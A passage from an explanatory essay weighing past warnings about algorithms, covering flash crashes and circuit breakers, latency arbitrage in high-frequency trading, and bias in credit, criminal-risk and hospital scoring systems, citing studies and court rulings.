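The CME defended the mutual fund company, saying the sale was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3 percent of the E-minis traded that day. But the day's total matters less than how much buyers could absorb in a few minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every E-mini account for that day and the three days before, and found that the fast traders and other short-term middlemen never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

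The same records show that the relationship between price changes and what the fast traders bought and sold was the same during the crash as on the previous three days, which complicates the popular picture of them fleeing the market. The more traditional market-makers did change their behaviour. This is only mildly reassuring, because even on a normal day the fast traders did little to steady prices, tending to buy in the seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling.

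Menkveld and Yueshen blame the crash on a broken connection between markets in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019). Traders who profit from price gaps between E-minis and shares usually let a large seller of E-minis reach buyers in other markets indirectly. If those traders stop, the seller has only the buyers in the E-mini market. The researchers call their evidence for this "suggestive". In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, they compare the early signs of a crash to the mild waves that arrive before an earthquake's damaging ones, and argue for monitoring those signs.

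If they are right, regulation is partly to blame. New rules in 2005 encouraged competition between American exchanges, and by February 2011 the New York Stock Exchange handled about 24 percent of the trading in its listed shares, down from around 80 percent.

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. Sarao had practised spoofing, placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept, so that other traders and their programs would misjudge how many people wanted to sell. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The original charges had carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, but he helped the government identify other cheats and received a year of home detention. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed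 for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. That seems about right, since his guilty plea establishes that he broke the law but not how far prices would have fallen without him.

These explanations can all be partly true, and each involves automation: a slow investor's crude selling program, fast traders with little capital, and a man fooling other people's software. A crash of this kind can be severe without automation. Automation was already a factor in 1987, when US shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day and selling by computer-driven strategies made the fall worse, but the speed of the 2010 crash was new.

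### Two forecasts

Haldane built a general theory on the Flash Crash. A market-maker who buys shares risks a fall in price before selling them, and risks trading with someone who knows more. The bid-ask spread works as an insurance premium against both. Fast firms can charge a lower premium in calm markets because they hold shares only briefly, and this drives slower market-makers out of business. In a crash, the risk jumps, so the fast firms raise their premium steeply or stop quoting. The slower firms that might have stepped in have either left or can't see current prices. During the Flash Crash, quotes for more than 1,000 stocks arrived up to 35 seconds late.

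He put part of this into a formula. The range R that a price may cover over a time T is roughly

R = κ × σ × T^H

where σ is the price's volatility, κ is a constant, and H is the Hurst coefficient, named after an engineer who studied the flooding of the Nile. If each price change is independent of the last, H is 0.5, and the range over 100 periods is 10 times the range over one. If large moves tend to follow each other, as large floods did on the Nile, H is higher. At 0.9, the range over 100 periods is about 63 times as wide. Anyone who has to hold shares for a while then faces much larger possible losses and will charge more to trade, or refuse. He cited a study in which H for a selection of US shares had risen steadily above 0.5 since about 2005, when fast trading took off.

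His other evidence was weaker. Share prices were more volatile and moved together more between 2005 and 2010 than between 1990 and 2004. But the later period includes the 2008 financial crisis, which had many causes besides fast trading. He acknowledged that two things happening together doesn't prove that one caused the other.

The British government's Foresight programme asked over 150 experts from more than 20 countries to consider how computer trading would develop up to 2022. Its report, *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (Government Office for Science, 2012), found that spreads had narrowed and trading costs had fallen, and found no direct evidence that fast trading had made markets more volatile. But it warned of "periodic illiquidity", because the new market-makers had little capital, held few shares and had no duty to keep trading when markets were under stress.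 It also used the term "normalisation of deviance", from research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, to describe how people stop worrying about small crashes that keep ending harmlessly, until one ends badly.

These two forecasts are more similar than they seem, because a market can be just as volatile on average and still have worse moments if long calm spells offset them. In both, trading is cheap and easy on most days, with sudden gaps on a few. Haldane went further, suggesting that faster markets might have more severe crashes and that the damage might spread and last. The forecasts are also not fully independent, since Haldane contributed to the early stages of the Foresight project.

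### What happened next

| Event | What set it off | Size and duration | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Faulty installation of the firm's own software | Millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes | A loss of more than $460 million for Knight |
| US Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014 | No single known cause | Ten-year yield fell 0.16 percentage points and rebounded in 12 minutes | Little, though it alarmed regulators |
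| US shares and funds, 24 August 2015 | Worry about China's economy | Dow Jones index fell almost 1,100 points soon after opening, then recovered part of it | Losses for people who sold funds far below the value of their contents |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | No single known cause; thin trading in the middle of the night in London | About 9 percent against the dollar, mostly reversed within minutes | Losses for some traders |
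| US shares, February and March 2020 | The pandemic | S&P 500 fell 34 percent in under five weeks | Index back at its old high by August |
| European shares, 2 May 2022 | A Citigroup trader's typing error | Main Swedish index fell by up to 8 percent, mostly reversed within minutes | Trading losses and £61.6 million in British fines for Citigroup |

Knight was a large market-maker. Its technicians had copied new trading code onto seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where an instruction meant for the new code activated an old function that the firm had stopped using years before. That function kept sending orders because it no longer registered when they had been filled. Some share prices jumped, but the market as a whole kept working, and Knight bore the loss. It needed an emergency rescue within days and merged with a rival the next year. The failure happened because nobody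 had checked the eighth server and nobody could stop the orders quickly. Slavin's worry, that people could no longer read the programs, did not apply here, since Knight's engineers could read theirs and investigators later explained the failure almost line by line.

The Treasury episode fits the forecasts better. The market for US government debt is among the largest and easiest to trade in the world, and no news that day justified such a swing. But the regulators who investigated it found that fast firms kept quoting narrow spreads through the worst minutes, though for much smaller amounts, while the banks' dealers tended to widen theirs. So liquidity shrank under stress, as Haldane had predicted, and the slower firms he had hoped would step in were no more reliable than the fast ones.

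Brogaard and colleagues (2018) studied this more systematically, using records of fast trading on the Nasdaq exchange. Fast traders usually dampened an extreme move in a single share by trading against it, but they stopped doing so when several shares made extreme moves at once. If that pattern is general, fast traders help to contain small disruptions but not large ones, which is close to Haldane's theory.

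The August 2015 crash also matched a forecast by Madhavan (2012) in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*. He expected the reforms after 2010 to soften future disruptions, but thought another flash crash was still possible, "albeit with a different catalyst". Exchange-traded funds hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper. That morning, many of the shares in the baskets had not opened or had stopped trading, so nobody could be sure what the funds were worth, and some funds fell by a third or more.

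Much of the danger comes from ordinary carelessness, as the error at Citigroup shows. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. He dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, only the first few of which were visible. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but $189 billion went through to a selling algorithm. The algorithm worked faster than colleagues could catch the mistake, and it had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order.

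Prices can also jump suddenly. On 7 April 2025, a false report that the United States would pause new tariffs moved the S&P 500 from a loss of more than 4 percent to a gain of more than 3 percent within an hour. The index fell back when the White House denied the report. The Government Office for Science had expected programs to get better at analysing news. Programs that trade on headlines probably sped up the jump, but many people also believed the report, and it isn't clear how much of the move each group caused.

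In 2020 the SEC's staff reviewed the research on algorithmic trading at Congress's direction. They concluded that it had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some kinds of it could worsen periods of unusual stress. The Foresight experts had said nearly the same thing eight years earlier. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* pointed out that there was still no regulator that could see trading in both Treasury bonds and Treasury futures, although trouble could spread from one to the other instantly.

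### Did circuit breakers prevent something worse?

US exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers since 1988, after the 1987 crash. The Flash Crash was not deep enough to trigger them, and the exchanges tightened the rules in 2012. Trading in all US shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, stops again at 13 percent, and ends for the day at 20 percent. The two shorter halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

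Price bands forbid trades in an individual share at prices too far above or below its average over the last five minutes. The limit is 5 percent for most large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes in late 2010.

There is a good case that the bands and the ban averted a repeat of the one-cent trades. On 24 August 2015 investors again rushed to sell when buyers were scarce, and although some funds fell much too far, no large company traded for a cent. The closest thing to a recurrence came in June 2024, when a fault in the software that publishes the bands let Berkshire Hathaway shares worth over $600,000 each trade at about $185. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

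The evidence for halting the whole market is weaker. The usual example is the five-second pause in 2010. E-minis began to recover as soon as it ended, and Haldane credited it with giving human traders time to think and to buy. But this is only one case, and prices that low might have attracted buyers anyway.

The market-wide breakers had their first real test under the new rules in March 2020, when they stopped trading on four days.

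| Day | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m., one second after opening | −12% |
| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu, two of the largest fast traders. Its members know the system well, but they were assessing rules that they run and trade under. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This doesn't mean the halts failed, since they exist to prevent panic and can't undo a pandemic's damage to business. But nobody can know what would have happened without them,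 so by the standard used here, the claim that they averted a crash is plausible but unproven.

Badly designed halts can do harm. China introduced a market-wide breaker on 4 January 2016 with triggers at 5 and 7 percent, and it closed the market early that day. On 7 January it closed the market again after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the breaker that evening. Investors seem to have hurried to sell before the next trigger halted trading. The MWCB Working Group considered lowering the American trigger from 7 to 5 percent but rejected the idea because the industry had had bad experiences with low triggers.

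Stopping one market can also unsettle another. On one day in August 2015, the price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses, which made it harder for traders to keep fund prices in line with the value of the funds' holdings. The DESK reports that, according to the Bank of England, pauses at the CME may have amplified the fall in sterling in 2016. Currency traders elsewhere use CME futures to judge the right price, so some of their programs presumably stopped quoting when the futures paused.

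### Verdict

The warning about frequency was partly right. Sudden falls that reverse within minutes have kept happening, and they have reached government bonds and major currencies, which people had thought were too heavily traded to be at risk. The Government Office for Science was right to warn of periodic illiquidity. It is unclear whether such falls are more common than they were before fast trading, partly because the two periods are hard to compare. Around 2000, the New York Stock Exchange took about 20 seconds to execute an average order, so a crash and recovery could hardly have happened within one minute. There is also no good evidence that fast trading made prices more volatile in general.

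The fear that flash crashes would become deeper did not come true. No later flash crash in US shares produced prices as extreme as those of May 2010, partly because of new rules.

The crashes did little lasting damage, mainly to people who sold at the bottom and to firms such as Knight whose own controls had failed. The deepest fall on the list, in 2020, took weeks and had an obvious cause outside the market. Haldane's larger fear, that a crash among trading algorithms would spread through the financial system and persist, has not come true. But he was describing the risk of a rare event, and fifteen years of mostly harmless crashes can't rule that out.

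## Did the fastest traders make investing dearer for everyone else?

Michael Lewis claimed in *Flash Boys* that the US stock market is rigged on ordinary trading days, not just during rare flash crashes. On 60 Minutes, he blamed exchanges and big Wall Street banks as well as high-frequency traders. Asked who the victims were, he said, "Everybody who has an investment in the stock market", as quoted in The Billfold's *Michael Lewis Tackles the Rigging of the Stock Market* (2014). In Bloomberg's *High-frequency traders are ripping off investors* (2014), he estimated that the traders took tens of billions of dollars. He thought it was "just nuts" that their methods were legal.

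*What's the big deal about Michael Lewis and high-frequency trading?* (Pathe, 2014) collected some of the replies to Lewis. Clifford Asness and Michael Mendelson of AQR, an investment firm, argued that fast traders mostly did the old job of market-making with computers that cost much less than Wall Street traders, and that competition forced them to pass most of the saving on to investors. AQR is a customer of the fast traders, so its defence of them carries some weight. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin thought Lewis had picked the wrong victims and culprits. He saw big institutions fighting each other while the exchanges sold faster access to whoever paid most.

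### A race to an old price

The traders Lewis described buy shares ahead of an investor's order, then sell them to that investor at a higher price. Economists have mostly studied a broader practice called latency arbitrage, profiting from a price that is a tiny fraction of a second out of date.

Suppose a market-maker offers 1,000 shares at £10.00 on two exchanges, and a burst of buying on the first exchange moves the price there to £10.05. News of the change takes time to reach the second exchange. Between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, the delay is 185 to 341 microseconds (millionths of a second), as the appeals judge Rosenbaum (2026) noted in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Until the market-maker reacts, the old offer of £10.00 stays on the second exchange. Fast traders send orders to buy at that price, while the market-maker sends a message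 to cancel the offer. The exchange processes whichever message arrives first. If it is the cancellation, no trade takes place. If it is an order to buy, the trader gets £10,050 worth of shares for £10,000, and the market-maker loses £50.

Traders call this "sniping". The odds favour the snipers because many firms may be trying to buy while only one is trying to cancel. If ten equally fast firms race and one of them owns the quote, the owner loses nine times in ten.

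Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the race on the design of the exchanges. An exchange that accepts orders at any instant and processes them one at a time must put one firm first, even if every firm learned the news at the same moment and owns the same equipment. There is always money to be made from being first, and better equipment only changes who makes it, so firms have a reason to keep spending on speed. Pathe reports that the Spread Networks cable between Chicago and New Jersey cost $300 million and saved three milliseconds.

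Investors pay for this even if nobody ever snipes them. If the bid-ask spread is an insurance premium, as Haldane thought, sniping is one more risk for it to cover. In a simplified version of the theory, with every price jump the same size, competition between market-makers brings the spread to the point where

I × h = (P + Q) × (J − h)

Here h is half the spread, which is what an investor pays per share to trade immediately, and I is the number of trades by ordinary investors. P is the number of times someone snipes a quote that public news has made out of date, Q is the number of trades by people with private information, and J is the size of the price jump. The left side is the market-maker's income and the right side is its losses.

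With 60 ordinary trades, 10 snipes, 20 informed trades and a price jump of 12 pence, the half-spread h is 4 pence. The market maker then earns 240 pence from the ordinary trades and loses 240 pence on the others. Without the sniping, h falls to 3 pence, which saves every investor a penny a share, including those whose orders were never involved in a race between fast traders.

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions as the remedy. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. The owner of an old quote would usually have time to cancel it. If the quote was still there at the auction, the snipers would have to outbid each other, pushing the price towards £10.05 and leaving them little profit.

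### Computers did make trading cheaper

Good evidence supports the industry's reply. Until 2003, clerks on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange typed in each share's best prices by hand. The exchange then introduced software that published them automatically, starting with six large companies in January, adding more than 200 others over the next two months, and switching the rest in May. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?*, used the staggered start to compare shares that had the new system with those still waiting for it. Trading programs became more active once they received prices faster, and spreads on large companies' shares narrowed.

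The gain from this one change was modest. In a 2008 version of the paper, Hendershott and colleagues estimated that, for the largest companies, half the quoted spread fell by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of one percent) and the cost people actually paid fell by 0.17. They found no clear effect for small companies, perhaps because most of those switched on the same day, which left little to compare.

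The study only partly supports Asness and Mendelson, however. The firms supplying the quotes earned more per trade after the change, so at first they kept some of the benefit. The researchers suspect that few rivals had good algorithms yet.

The timing of the fall in trading costs is a bigger problem for the industry's argument. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, point out that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people. The race to go from thousandths of a second to millionths came later, so the earlier savings don't show that investors gained anything from that race.

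### Finding the losers

For years nobody could say how much latency arbitrage cost, because ordinary market records include new orders, trades and successful cancellations but not failed attempts. If a trader is too late to trade on an outdated quote, or the firm that posted it is too late to cancel, the attempt isn't recorded, so a race between five firms looks like a single trade.

But the exchange tells each loser that its message failed, and it keeps those replies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to get the full record of messages from the London Stock Exchange. The record contained about 2.2 billion messages and covered the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

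Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. That window was usually about 200 microseconds and never more than 500.

The average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Chance would have produced fewer than four a day. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. A company's races together lasted about 0.04 seconds a day but accounted for 22 percent of the trading in its shares.

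Six firms won 82 percent of the races and also accounted for most of the losses, since they were usually racing each other. Snipers won about nine races in ten, and in the rest the owners of the old quotes cancelled them in time. The six firms did about 80 percent of the buying and selling against old quotes but had posted only 42 percent of those quotes, so on balance they were taking money from slower participants. The researchers thought this pattern fitted the claim that the market was "rigged" better than the view of Bill Harts, a lobbyist for fast traders, that widespread latency arbitrage was "a myth". But the slower participants include banks and other trading firms, and the data don't show how many were investing on behalf of the public.

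### What it costs to trade £100,000

The average race was worth only about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had a loss one second later. But there were some 71,000 races a day, and together the gains equalled 0.53 basis points of the value of all trading outside the races.

On a £100,000 trade, the races would cost the investor £5.30, roughly a sixth of the £32 or so the investor would pay through the spread. The researchers' best-known figure, that ending latency arbitrage would make liquidity 17 percent cheaper, comes from this share. The figure is a theoretical calculation, since no exchange in the study had tried ending latency arbitrage.

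The results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The table shows the main estimate alongside estimates that use a much stricter definition and a much looser one.

| | Within 50 microseconds | Main estimate | Within 3 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trading that happens in races | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Cost on a £100,000 trade | £2.20 | £5.30 | £13.10 |
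| Possible cut in the cost of liquidity | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| Value worldwide in 2018 | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

The worldwide figures are the least certain, because they apply the London rate to share trading everywhere. American trading is spread over many more exchanges, which could give the fastest traders more outdated quotes to exploit. The figures also leave out bonds, currencies, futures and off-exchange trading.

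Even so, the estimates suggest that Lewis's number was too high. The three big American exchange groups account for about $2.8 billion of the main estimate and $4.9 billion of the highest one. If Lewis meant that fast traders took tens of billions a year from American investors, his figure was at least four times too high. But the estimates may miss some of what he described. The method can't detect a trader so far ahead that nobody else tries to compete, because there are no failed messages. The researchers also didn't identify what set off each race, so nobody knows how many began when a fast trader spotted an investor's order.

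One household would lose very little. If a manager replaced every share in a £100,000 pension once a year, that would mean £200,000 of trading and a loss of about £11. Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary savers don't need to consider the charge when planning for retirement. A fund that trades £1 billion would pay £53,400, which is a small amount for the fund, but the charge is attractive to the few firms that collect it from everyone.

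Both sides can therefore be right, because they make different comparisons. Asness and Mendelson compare today's market with the one run by people on trading floors, and today's is cheaper. Budish and his colleagues compare it with a market that keeps the computers but removes the race, which would probably be cheaper still.

### Speed bumps

Brad Katsuyama, the hero of *Flash Boys*, helped to start an exchange called IEX, which delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. IEX's software tracks prices on other exchanges and can often correct an old quote while the snipers' orders are still in the coil. Without that software the coil would achieve nothing, because delaying all orders equally doesn't change which arrives first.

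The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016. Within a year, three other exchanges had applied for similar delays or order types, according to WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown*. In 2020 the SEC let IEX extend its protection to publicly displayed quotes. The fast trader Citadel Securities challenged that decision in court and lost in 2022.

IEX then planned a market for options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares and funds but some 1.5 million options, so when one share price moves, a market-maker may have to correct hundreds or thousands of quotes at once. The SEC approved it in September 2025. Citadel Securities sued again, disputing that latency arbitrage exists in options markets, and lost again on 29 May 2026. In a notice that month, OPRA (2026), which distributes American options prices,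 gave 2 October as the planned opening date.

In her ruling, Rosenbaum wrote that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage. She took the figure from an estimate by the Financial Conduct Authority, which appears to be the same research as the London study, so the ruling doesn't independently confirm that study. The court was also deciding whether the SEC had acted lawfully, which is an easier test than proving how much investors lose.

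IEX remains small, with a little over 2.5 percent of US stock trading according to Markets Media's *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange*. Perhaps most brokers don't think the saving is worth the trouble, but any new exchange also finds it hard to grow because traders prefer to go where others already trade.

Batch auctions have made less headway, and the main stock exchanges still handle orders one at a time. In a talk summarised in a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, Budish suggested that this is because exchanges earn much more from selling data and speed than from trading fees, so an exchange that made speed worthless would give up one of its best products.

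### Verdict

Lewis was partly right. Fast traders do collect a small charge on a very large amount of trading, and a handful of firms get most of the money. But the best estimates of the total are far below the tens of billions he claimed, and the best-documented cost to investors is a slightly wider spread, not a trader jumping ahead of their particular order.

The evidence does not support the stronger claim that fast traders made investing more expensive than it used to be. Automation had already cut costs by much more than the races between fast traders now add.

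Exchanges sell speed openly, and even the fastest firms lose many races, so the market isn't "rigged" in the sense that someone secretly fixes the result. Lewis was closer to the truth about the rules, which reward firms for being a few microseconds faster at something that doesn't benefit investors. Citadel Securities has twice gone to court to stop an exchange from offering different rules.

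## Did secret scores make unfair decisions about loans, jobs and jail?

Races between trading programs cost each saver a few pounds a year, but a person can lose a mortgage, a job or months of freedom because of a bad score, and may never find out why. Citron and Pasquale complained that such scores are secret, often wrong, biased, and hard to challenge. Pasquale extended the criticism to search engines and finance in *The Black Box Society*.

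Citron and Pasquale's main example was the American credit score. FICO, the company that devised it in 1956, and the credit bureaus that keep the underlying files disclose roughly how much weight each category carries, but not the formula. Borrowers can therefore learn that the share of their credit limit they use affects their score, but not whether using 25 percent is worse than using 15. Citron and Pasquale also cited a government complaint about a credit card company that rated customers as riskier if they used their cards to pay for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs.

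They argued that scores can be biased even if no programmer is prejudiced. If discrimination leaves members of a group with less money, more of them will pay bills late. The late payments go into their files, and the scoring program treats them as neutral evidence that these people are unreliable.

### Errors in credit files

Citron and Pasquale cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29 percent of people had credit scores that differed by at least 50 points between bureaus. They took this as a sign that many scores were arbitrary. But some lenders report to only one or two of the three big bureaus, so scores can differ because the bureaus have different information. A borrower can still be worse off if the bank happens to use the lowest score.

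The FTC measured credit report errors directly in a study it completed in 2012. It recruited 1,001 people who roughly matched the general public, and a helper went through their reports with them. The participants disputed whatever looked wrong, and FICO recalculated their scores.

| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found an error that might affect their score | 1 in 4 |
| Got a bureau to correct an error | 1 in 5 |
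| Saw their score change | Slightly more than 1 in 10 |
| Saw it change by more than 25 points | About 1 in 20 |
| Saw it change by more than 100 points | 1 in 250 |

The FTC concluded that 5 percent of consumers had errors in their credit reports that could make them pay more for things like car loans and insurance. The credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, interpreted the same study more favorably in *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*. Both readings fit the figures. The other 95 percent had no errors that serious, but roughly 200 million Americans have credit files, so 5 percent is about 10 million people.

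Later estimates of credit report errors depend on who checked. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44 percent of volunteers who obtained their reports found a mistake, and 27 percent found one about their debts. People who already suspect a problem are probably more likely to volunteer. In a representative survey by Consumer Reports in 2021, only 12 percent of those who had ever checked their reports said they had found errors, though nobody helped them check and they may have missed some. Of those who found errors, only 57 percent got them corrected after a dispute.

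Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, but this is poor evidence that credit files have got worse. The agency blames much of the rise on credit repair firms and social media influencers abusing its complaints system, according to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026).

### Equally reliable, unequally wrong

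The most heated argument about bias was over COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend on a scale from 1 to 10. Some American courts consult such scores when they decide on bail, parole or sentences. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, about 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had been given a score of 5 or more, which ProPublica counted as "high risk".

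COMPAS does not use race as an input. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a flag meant the same thing for everyone, because about the same share of flagged defendants of each race went on to reoffend. ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers, as an invented example can show. Suppose that in each of two groups, a score flags 70 percent of the people who go on to reoffend, and 70 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

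| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 of 500 | 60 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A flag is equally trustworthy in both groups, yet a harmless person in Group A is four times as likely to get one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

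F = r / (1 − r) × (1 − c) / c × k

F is the false positive rate, r is the share of the group that reoffends, c is the share of flags that are correct, and k is the share of reoffenders the score flags. If c and k are the same for two groups but r differs, F must differ too. Group A's false positive rate could fall to 7.5 percent while 70 percent of its flags were still correct, but the score would then flag only 17.5 percent of the group's reoffenders.

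*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that give a probability rather than a flag. It considered three conditions: a given score means the same probability of reoffending in each group, reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and non-reoffenders have the same average score in each group. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof applies to any method of estimating risk, so a human judge who estimates risks faces the same conflict.

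In the Broward data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Because those rates differed, any score whose flags were equally reliable for both groups would have had different error rates for the two groups. Chouldechova found that the imbalance remained when she raised the cut-off. ProPublica's figures alone therefore don't show that Northpointe built a biased program.

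*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) goes further and argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. One reason to agree is that a group's rate depends on who is in it. If police started arresting lots of harmless people in one neighbourhood, the false positive rate there would fall because most of them would get low risk scores, but nobody would be better off.

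But Northpointe's test is also flawed, because the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing, and a score can pass the test by correctly predicting whom police will arrest. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) also reports that COMPAS flagged more black defendants than went on to reoffend, and fewer white defendants than did, although it attributes this to the same kind of arithmetic.

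Chouldechova thinks the use of a score matters as much as its error rates. If a flag leads to more jail time, unequal error rates mean that more people in one group serve that extra time despite being harmless. If a flag leads to drug treatment or help finding work, the same errors do much less damage. Statistical tests can't determine which errors a court should care about most.

### Accurate about the wrong thing

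The clearest case of bias came from a score that passed a test much like Northpointe's. American hospitals used the score to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the score at one large hospital and found that its cost predictions were about equally good for black and white patients.

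But the health system had spent less on black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. So black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral, they had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the black share of patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

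This strongly supports the loop Citron and Pasquale described, since past unequal treatment became an apparently neutral number. But it is evidence against the idea that scores can't be fixed. Researchers with access to the data found the fault and showed how to correct most of it, which would be hard to do with a biased doctor.

Sweeney's finding that typically black names brought up more "arrest" ads is more ambiguous. She searched for more than 2,000 names, and the difference was about 25 percent for one company's ads on a news site. The ads appeared even for people with no record. The company might have chosen the wording, or Google's software might have favored the version that got more clicks. She also didn't measure whether employers who saw such an ad turned anyone down.

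In lending, the question is whether programs treat people worse than loan officers do. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) examined mortgages for which government-backed companies take on the risk of default. These companies charge lenders a set fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the deposit, so once lenders have paid it, they have no risk-based reason to charge similar borrowers different rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates, which cost them over $450 million a year in total.

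Online lenders that relied mainly on algorithms had gaps similar to those of traditional lenders on these mortgages, and smaller gaps on some government-insured loans, so automation evidently neither caused the problem nor solved it.

Scores can also be unfair because they are less informative about some people. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to mortgage records. A widely used credit score was 7 to 9 percent worse at predicting default for minority or low-income applicants than for others. This can hurt these groups even if the score doesn't rate them too low, because a lender who can't tell which applicants would repay will reject more of those who would.

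Many of these applicants have "thin files", with few past loans for the program to learn from. Blattner and Nelson tried training separate models for each group and using more advanced machine learning, but neither closed much of the gap. In their model of the mortgage market, better data that made scores equally precise for minority applicants would cut the difference in approval rates by about half. But people who can't get loans don't build up the records that would help them get one later.

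Citron and Pasquale wanted experts to inspect the code for bias. Inspection would have helped with the hospital score, but it would do little for someone whose file is nearly empty.

### Compared with a judge

An unfair score can still be fairer than the person it replaces. Bail decisions are well suited to comparing the two, because American judges decide whether to jail a defendant before trial partly by predicting what the defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on bail decisions in New York City.

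The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if they had gone free. The researchers dealt with this by relying on differences in strictness between judges who see similar cases. They could take the defendants whom a lenient judge released, use the program to pick some to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compare the results with that judge's.

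In the simulation, using the program could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing missed dates. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1 percent.

In one experiment, COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than people recruited online. Dressel and Farid (2018) gave these people short descriptions of Broward defendants and asked who would reoffend. Their pooled guesses were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Lin and colleagues (2020) found that people did worse than statistical programs when nobody told them after each guess whether it was right. Judges rarely get feedback that quickly, so the later experiment is probably closer to a courtroom.

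These comparisons set a program against a person, but in practice a judge sees the score and then decides. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing, and found that judges responded to the scores but often overrode them for young defendants, whom the program rated as high risk because of their age and whom judges tended to treat more leniently. Neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably. The large gains in the New York simulation seem to depend on judges following the program's recommendations, and Virginia's judges had decent moral reasons for departing from them.

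### Scores for streets and suspects

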